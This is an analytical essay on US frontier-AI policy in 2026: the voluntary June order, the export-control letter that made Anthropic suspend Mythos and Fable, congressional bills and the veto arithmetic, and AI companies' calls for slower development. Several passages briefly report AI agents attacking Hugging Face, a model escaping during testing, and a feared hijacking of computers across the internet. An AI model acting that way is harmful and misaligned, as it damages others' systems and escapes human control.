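Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. It sets up a staged release in which a developer gives the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days, then offers it to "trusted partners", who can use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and only then releases it to everyone else. The May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Every stage is voluntary. Fortune reported that the May draft was voluntary too, so Sacks and his allies shortened a review that companies could already have declined. Any White House officials who wanted compulsory review had lost that argument before Trump cancelled the earlier signing.

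In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called it the industry's "latest victory". The White House denied on social media that it was overseeing models at all, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The first two descriptions are both fair, since the order went further than anything Trump had done before but not nearly as far as the companies had feared.

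Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay". It also barred suppliers from switching off systems that soldiers depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The government wanted to see dangerous models early partly so that it could use them.

### The Fable incident

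American export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. On 12 June Lutnick signed one of these "is-informed" letters to Anthropic, covering Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public with extra safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could have access to either model anywhere in the world. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

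The letter didn't mention Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' citizenship. The government didn't publish the letter, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes.

Officials worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, according to KQ2 (2026). Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had raised its own concerns about the company's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the problems had been reckless (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous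 release, but it wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to give its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Commerce let Anthropic supply certain trusted partners, and on 30 June the department ended the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

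This restriction was very severe by the standards of state law. Violating export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, while the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. The 2018 statute behind the export rules also exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review.

### Who pulled which way

The people who wanted more control over the models were mostly security and economic officials, and they disagreed among themselves. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, openly disdained Anthropic, while a source told Axios that Bessent was "the more reasonable actor" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Officials also fought over who should test the models. Some wanted to send the testing through the National Security Agency, while others said that only CAISI had the right staff, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. CAISI had about 30 people, less than $15 million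 a year, and agreements with five companies.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had also told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while they put the June order into effect. In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but it kept the framework secret and still hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

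Investors and technology advisers opposed the rules, arguing that they would give China the lead. Their greatest advantage was access to Trump. A few phone calls before 21 May apparently had more effect than the weeks officials had spent drafting the order.

Populists in Trump's coalition distrust the same companies for different reasons. In September, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, appeared alongside Bernie Sanders to urge the government to slow the AI race. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) called this perhaps the strangest sight of the week. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants the Energy Department to run a compulsory testing programme, told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he would like to "firm it up" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).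 Although Hawley could write bills and Bannon could rouse an audience, neither worked in the White House, and there is little sign that either changed what Trump signed.

### Back to opposition

Trump dismissed the heads of the leading laboratories when they called for a slower pace in September, though he could have cited them in support of his June order. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for raising dangers that wouldn't happen, according to Basu. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Speaker Johnson said the companies could police themselves. Not every Republican agreed. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to go first.

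On 29 September, Trump gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the White House to sign an accord. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks treated it as the end of the matter, while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said it was only a start.

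An executive order the same day changed the government's official term for AI to "Super Intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order placed no duty on developers. Days later, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The testing centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials began reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

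| Date | Measure | Could a company refuse? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's reporting duty | – | Nothing federal has replaced it |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with five developers | Yes | The centre still operates, closer to the White House |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on early government access | Yes | In force, with no published framework as of September |
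| 12 June 2026 | Export licence for Fable and Mythos | No | Ended on 30 June |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Yes | In place, with no legal penalties |

No general federal rule therefore requires American developers to test a frontier model or show it to anyone before release, but the government still has the power to send another letter like Lutnick's.

### Did anyone take it as a warning?

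In May, Trump looked like the unlikely sponsor in Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum game. He had opposed AI regulation for more than a year, so his proposal to review models should have persuaded people that something had changed.

There is little evidence that it did. Pollsters don't seem to have asked voters about the May turn, and the people who welcomed it most warmly had been worried for years. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI, called it a recognition that the big companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Among the critics of Trump quoted in The Week, Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought Trump was merely rediscovering the point of policies he had scrapped, and Parmy Olson of Bloomberg expected technology executives to write the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, responded to the military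 memorandum by demanding hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI left Americans exposed. Democrats did begin to treat AI as much more urgent in September, but they were responding to warnings from the laboratories.

The companies had the least to learn because they had built the models. They treated the order as a negotiation over how many days the government would get.

The public already knew about the danger from Mythos because Anthropic had announced it in April, so the only new information in Trump's reaction was that his security officials took it seriously. Trump also gave up very little by issuing his order, which made it weak evidence of danger, like Newsom's signature on SB 53.

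The letter to Anthropic was far from voluntary, but the company's quarrel with the Defense Department made it much weaker evidence that Fable was dangerous. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Fable is dangerous, and that officials would act in 90 per cent of cases where a model was dangerous. If officials had no grudge against the company and would act by mistake in 10 per cent of harmless cases, the letter raises the observer's estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent. If a grudge would make them act in 60 per cent of harmless cases, the letter raises it only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or 39 per cent. The letter would have been much better evidence of danger if Lutnick had sent it to a company on good terms with the president.

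Trump's return to opposing restrictions in September further weakened his credibility. In the referendum game, voters take such a reversal by a sceptic as evidence that the danger has passed. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the laboratories were more alarmed than they had been in May. Voters who noticed this had reason to conclude that Trump's position depended on something other than the danger, which would lead them to discount his May turn as well.

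### Why it did not become law

The simplest reason there is no testing law is that Trump never asked for one. In March he asked Congress to preempt state rules, and he didn't add a testing requirement to that request in May or June. He could have backed Hawley's bill. The secrecy of the August framework also made it harder for anyone else to pass a law, because members of Congress could hardly write a procedure they hadn't seen into law.

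The Fable incident might have produced a law if it had gone on longer. Anthropic wanted a statute to replace the letter, but it got its models back when the controls ended, and most of the pressure for a statute disappeared. An election was also approaching, and Cukierman and Tommasi's expectation effect would have favoured the Democrats. Trump never gave that as a reason for not seeking a law, and a mild one might have helped him with voters.

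On one reading, the White House did change course, and the investors stopped it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House in early May as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Lutnick, who in 2025 had mocked safety standards as a cover for censorship, was by then responsible for a centre testing models from five companies. Officials had written a broader order that was ready to sign when Sacks and others intervened. If Sacks had not called, the president might have been publicly committed to reviewing models, and Republicans in Congress would have found it harder to call a testing law a left-wing idea.

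On the other reading, the administration wanted power over particular companies and never intended a rule for all of them. The June order expressly disclaimed licensing. The letter to Anthropic was secret, and OpenAI received a request instead of an order. A statute would have limited the government as well as the companies by defining what counts as dangerous and letting developers appeal. Trump's September post fits this reading closely, since he opposed new guardrails while boasting of the power he already had. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had concluded in June that the new documents were consistent with the administration's preference for low regulation.

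The second reading fits more of what Trump himself did. The first is probably true of some of his officials, who saw what Mythos could do and wanted a regular procedure for the next such model. They needed a president willing to bind himself, and by 21 May at the latest it was clear that Trump was not, whereas Reagan had stood by his missile offer for six years.

### Votes, belief, enforcement and durability

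The administration needed no votes for anything it did, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether a restriction could pass Congress. The May turn persuaded few people who weren't already worried, and the September posts undid most of that gain.

Enforcement was fast on 12 June, when a leading American laboratory withdrew its best models the same day it received a letter from the administration. State officials can do nothing comparable under their new AI laws. But a coalition also has to enforce rules against its friends, and the administration used its strongest power on the company its defence secretary was fighting. If OpenAI received a similar letter after the Hugging Face attack, neither side has disclosed it. The other measures impose no enforceable requirements. A company that broke the accord or refused the government early access would lose goodwill at the White House,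 which matters a lot under this president but is hard for outsiders to observe or predict.

The June order was still on the administration's list of AI policies, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, in October. It could easily last until January 2029, when a new president could rescind it as Trump did Biden's. The testing agreements have already survived a change of party and three names for the centre, perhaps because they require so little. The power to send an is-informed letter will probably outlast both, because it rests on a statute and regulations that long predate frontier AI. A Democratic president would inherit that power, along with the precedent of using it on a model. Companies that disliked the Fable letter under Trump may want a statute by then, if only to know what the next letter could cover.

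The accord may have more force than Trump intended. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. If a signatory promised at the White House to use outside evaluators and then didn't, a Democratic attorney general could sue it for misleading the public, under the kind of general law that California is using against OpenAI. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) found industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress days after they signed the accord.

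## Congress before and after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate five weeks after the AI companies signed Trump's accord. Under Republican leaders in 2026, neither chamber passed a binding restriction on frontier AI, although members of both parties had written several. Because Trump can still veto bills, passing a federal restriction still depends largely on how many Republicans support it.

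### The bills of 2026

Two days after Trump signed his voluntary order in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, joined by two more members from each party. On 23 July the same six introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares both with two other bipartisan bills.

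| Bill | Sponsors | What developers would have to do | Penalties and preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits | Up to $1 million a day. Blocks state laws on the development of models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The same six | Publish frameworks, undergo audits, report incidents and obey emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order. Blocks state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
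| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Submit advanced models to a federal testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Keep the ability to slow or shut down models, and report serious incidents | Up to $20 million a day |

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft. Much of the opposition concerned its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan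 to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should pass a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The privacy professionals' association IAPP noted that the draft gave no agency a veto over a model's release and relied on private auditors to examine models after training.

The sponsors met some of these objections in July by adding the emergency orders and narrowing preemption to three subjects, but they also removed the three-year limit on preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the block on state laws would start immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up.

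The July bill's Republican sponsors were Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Houchin cited OpenAI's loss of control that week as the kind of incident that should not stay behind closed doors. But all three had already backed the June draft, so the incident did not change their positions. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect and said Congress needed something that could pass and get signed. That is a fair explanation of why a Democrat would accept preemption under a Republican president.

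The Kill Switch Act is shorter and harsher. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, according to a Politico report reproduced by Ted Lieu's office. The homeland security secretary could order a company to slow a dangerous model or, as a last resort, shut it down. Tom's Hardware reported that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a repeat of OpenAI's escape, which inspired much of the support for the bill, would apparently not trigger the new power. Bill Gates objected to the whole idea, saying that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and that he would prefer compulsory monitoring.

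John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a similar duty in the Senate. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency, but the Senate blocked it in September, according to Giella (2026), *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have worked with Utah Republican Celeste Maloy on an outline for another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The milder Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct a federal agency to write standards for tracking AI agents, so it would not by itself impose a binding restriction on developers.

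### The September push

By the end of the summer, the Fable letter and the Hugging Face attack had made AI an urgent subject in Congress. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed their fears. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, several chief executives backed a slower pace of AI development.

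Members of Congress who already had bills used the moment to promote them. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to their leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked for a vote. Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender. Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Subramanyam founded a caucus for small AI businesses that also aims to start work on a federal framework.

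The Senate talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar came closest to producing a law. On 10 September senators expected to introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). By the next day they were disagreeing about how far it should go. On 14 September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft whose main provisions would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The same day, Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

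By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", that his committee could take it up only after the election, and that he was frustrated (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The draft's contents probably explain much of its failure. A power to block models is close to the licensing that Trump had disclaimed in June, so Republicans who voted for it would have been defying him seven weeks before an election. Democrats would have had to give up state laws in return, and they had good reason to expect a better bargaining position in January. Speaker Johnson had also signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for a six-week recess.

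Solender notes that bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises, citing the Congress that convened in January 2021, which passed large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety bills. President Biden wanted all three. September's push also followed a crisis, but this time the president opposed the result.

### Counting Republicans

The next Congress convenes in January 2027. A Senate majority for the Democrats means at least 51 seats, counting the independents who sit with them, because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties. A House majority means at least 218. At those minimum numbers, with everyone voting, Democrats would need this many Republicans:

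| Step | Votes needed | Democrats at the minimum | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 218 | 72 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 51 | 16 |

Each additional Democratic seat reduces the number of Republican votes needed by one, which doesn't help much with overriding a veto. Even with the 257 House seats they won in 2008, a very good year for them, Democrats would need 33 Republicans.

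Four Republican senators who will still be in office have backed proposals resembling a federal rule for frontier AI. Hawley and Kennedy wrote bills, Cruz negotiated one, and John Thune worked with Klobuchar on testing and reporting. Even if all four voted with Democrats, they would be five votes short of ending debate and twelve short of overriding a veto. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who objected to Trump's use of the word "hoax", did not run again.

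The four also want different things. Cruz led the attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, and Hawley opposed it. A bill with broad preemption might win over Cruz but lose Hawley and some Democrats, and a bill without it might do the reverse. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that wouldn't get an AI law past the president.

The House Republicans on record are Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin, Moran and Maloy, plus Lawler and Fry if support for standards or a general framework counts. Even if all seven serve in the next Congress, the sponsors would be up to 65 votes short of overriding a veto.

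Many members who never sponsored an AI bill would vote for one, but they might not vote to override a Trump veto. In January 2026 the House tried to override his vetoes of two minor bills that both chambers had passed without recorded opposition. The vote on one of them, for a water pipeline in Colorado, was 248 to 177, short of the two-thirds needed. Only 35 Republicans voted to override, and the other bill got less support. With 35 Republican votes, Democrats would need 255 seats to override a veto of an AI law. Money for local sewage works helped Congress override a Nixon veto in 1972, but in 2026 most House Republicans voted to uphold the veto of a pipeline that their party had supported weeks before.

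Before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella suggests he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Trump could also let a bill become law without his signature, which happens if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is in session.

Clinton improved the welfare bill by vetoing two versions, but he wanted a law. Trump has asked Congress for only one thing on AI, preemption of state rules, so that is what Democrats have to offer him. The FRONTIER Act already makes that kind of trade, with federal duties for the left and a single national standard for the right. Democrats may be demanding more since the election. In November Trahan sought to revise the bill so that stricter state laws could stand. That would please the bill's critics among safety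 groups but remove Trump's main reason to sign it.

Republicans had a motive to reach a deal before January, while they still controlled the schedule, and Democrats had a motive to wait. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

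### Bills that have to pass

Congress can make an AI provision harder to veto by attaching it to a bill the president needs. The usual choice is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Trump vetoed it once, in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. In the House, 109 Republicans voted to override, more than the 72 who could be needed to override a veto of an AI law.

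The precedent is encouraging for supporters of AI rules, but they shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Trump had lost the election and had three weeks left in office. Republicans were also voting to save soldiers' pay and a defence programme, and an AI provision would have passed with them. Trump could instead threaten a veto early, and the committee leaders negotiating the defence bill might then drop the provision to protect the rest. Republican leaders failed to get a block on state AI laws into the 2025 defence bill for a similar reason, because it had too many opponents.

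A rule tied to defence would be easier to justify. Congress could require outside testing of any model before a company sells it to the Pentagon. Because the requirement would be a condition of the contract, it would not cover a developer that gave up military work. Under this administration, the Pentagon would also decide how strictly to apply it.

Democrats could also use spending bills to stop the Justice Department's task force from suing states over AI laws, since these bills can forbid an agency to spend money on something. Spending bills are poorly suited to creating new duties for private companies because both chambers have rules against writing general law into them, although members often waive those rules. A veto would shut down parts of the government, and each party would try to blame the other.

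A smaller bill might work better as a vehicle because both parties want it. It would be a long-term renewal of the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. That renewal has been stuck in Congress. The June draft would have extended the law to 2035.

### What Democrats can do without a signature

A chamber can set up a committee and hold hearings without the president's approval. Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena the testing framework that the administration kept secret in August and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Edward Kennedy's airline hearings in 1975 embarrassed a regulator years before Congress changed the law, though the Republican administration supported him.

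Lieu wants a new bipartisan select committee in the House. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek. The atomic energy committee saw secret nuclear information and could write legislation, which joint committees normally cannot. Such a body could help with the test of belief, because a Republican's vote for a restriction would be stronger evidence to his colleagues if he had read the classified test results and not just the newspapers. But a new committee takes work and prestige away from existing ones, whose chairs seldom like that, and opponents in the Senate can filibuster the resolution that creates it.

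Slotkin has also joined Bernie Sanders in calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and the two held a news conference at the Capitol a week after the election. Sanders declared AI a national emergency. Slotkin compares AI to nuclear power, which the country learned to limit. She is a former CIA analyst from a state that Trump won in 2024, so her support for a pause is more surprising than his and probably better evidence that opinion is shifting.

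The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus responds to both that position and Trump's. George Whitesides of California, who founded it with Beyer and Moran, said that doing nothing or banning AI is a false choice. He wants narrow measures against the worst risks. The caucus has no formal powers, but it gives Republicans a way to work on AI safety without supporting a pause.

Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky who leaves the House in January, thinks none of this will matter. He argued that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on those laws, and said, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". He thinks change will have to come from a president and cabinet willing to break the pattern.

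### What voters want, and how much they care

Polls show large majorities in favour of AI rules. In the Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent wanted guardrails, 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Lieu cites polling in which 86 per cent of voters back the idea of his bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, says its own poll just before the election found that 81 per cent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people tell pollsters that they oppose safety, and campaigners commissioned or chose the last two polls.

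In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked a better question, which included a drawback of regulation, as Nixon's private poll on closing polluting factories did. About 3,100 adults chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. Since then, the incidents of 2026 have probably raised support, and Trump's description of the danger as a hoax may have lowered it among Republicans. The question was also about rules in general, and a slower pace is a much smaller drawback than a halt.

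If four in five Republicans already accept slower development in return for rules, an unlikely sponsor would do little to increase their support, at least for mild measures. The median voter would support a testing law even if a Democrat proposed it. A hawk's endorsement would still have some influence on support for a pause.

High support also doesn't mean that a member of Congress will lose votes by ignoring it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district, and 273,000 of them (91 per cent) want guardrails while 27,000 oppose them. If 1 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, the member would risk 2,730 votes by opposing guardrails and 2,700 by backing them. Industry donations could easily outweigh that 30-vote difference.

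People disagree about how many votes AI changed in November. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said people called it the "AI election" for a reason, and Sanders said AI had been a major issue all over the country. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail. Both could be true if AI came up often but seldom decided anyone's vote. Investors took the result seriously, and technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election.

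Voters' views will matter less than those of the nine or more Republican senators whom Democrats need. Somebody in the position Sam Nunn held in the SALT II debate could help persuade them. Obernolte is the nearest equivalent in the House, since he has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and has usually worried about regulating the technology too much. But he has asked for a large concession, the preemption of state laws, which the industry also wants. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, legislators learn most from an endorsement won with few concessions, so a sceptical senator would learn less from Obernolte's support for the FRONTIER Act than from his support for a bill that left state laws alone.

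### Who would enforce the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal, and its text shows how a law might fare under a president who dislikes it. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each also subject to the duties of the tiers below it.

1. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

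2. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. To count as large, a company needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. Using spending catches a laboratory that has raised billions but sells little, which a test based on revenue alone, like California's, could miss.

3. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

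Unlike the auditors in Illinois, the verifier decides whether, given the company's precautions, a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the verifier finds that such an incident may be imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

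The secretary could then suspend work on the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. Until a final order replaced it, the company could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The company could also ask the secretary for a hearing, with a decision within 30 days. Anyone who wilfully defied an order would risk ten years in prison.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision responds to the Fable letter and would give Anthropic most of the process it asked for in June. It wouldn't necessarily prevent another letter, because an official could base an export control on a lesser danger to national security. A president who likes having broad power over particular companies would still have a reason to refuse to sign the bill.

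Much of the enforcement would depend on the Commerce Department. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department first licenses one. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the department issued its first licence in January 2028, the first verifier would have to be in place in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. If the department licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. The block on state laws would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duty to publish a framework would start a year later. The block bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations". A court might take that to spare existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

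State attorneys general would provide some protection against federal neglect. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue companies for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that went a year without a framework could owe $365 million. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on. States also could not enforce an emergency order, which only the federal government could do.

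The law could also become less effective as the technology changed. The department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train a dangerous model with fewer operations would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

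## AI companies that ask to be regulated

The senators whose votes Democrats need for an AI law will hear from the companies it would bind, several of which now want one. When AI executives appealed for regulation in September 2026, both left and right were suspicious. That suspicion has sound economic grounds, though it applies much more to some of the companies' requests than to others. Still, if a sceptical politician's support persuades people because it is unexpected, a regulated company's support should too, since people usually expect an industry to fight rules on itself, as the carmakers did in 1970. A company also knows more about its own models than any senator does.

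### The September appeals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing improvement in AI models. The first is that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, which alarmed Amodei. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

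Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not propose halting training. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments, and those governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

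*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports the executives' responses. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements days earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the evaluators but didn't want a handful of companies in control.

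Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong reason to make their models safe, because nobody will use an AI agent that ignores instructions. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, without asking anyone else to wait (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang said companies should fix a product they think unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies, so an outsider can learn about as little from his opposition as from a campaigner's support.

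### What the companies did about actual rules

| Company | Slower pace, September 2026 | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Endorsed California's SB 53; opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Supported it | Fought SB 1047; asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws |
| Google | Supported it | Fought SB 1047; signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers |
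| xAI | Supported it | Musk backed SB 1047; the company later sued over a California law on disclosing training data |
| Meta | Opposed it | Fought SB 1047; refused to sign the European code |
| Nvidia | Opposed it | Lobbied against limits on chip exports |

Anthropic and Meta have taken fairly consistent and opposing positions on regulation, while OpenAI has changed its position considerably. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. Five months later, OpenAI offered to support state laws that strengthened AI safety.

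### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert studied a decision-maker who can't judge a complicated matter herself and has to rely on someone's simple recommendation. He showed that she may do better to ask an adviser who shares her leaning than a neutral expert, because only the like-minded adviser can change her mind.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that frontier AI is dangerous enough to need a licensing law, and she will vote for one only if her estimate rises above 70 per cent.

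| Who recommends the law | How often, if AI is dangerous | How often, if it isn't | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner for AI safety | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| A neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| A friend of the industry | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| A company that would profit from the law | 95% | 70% | 37% |

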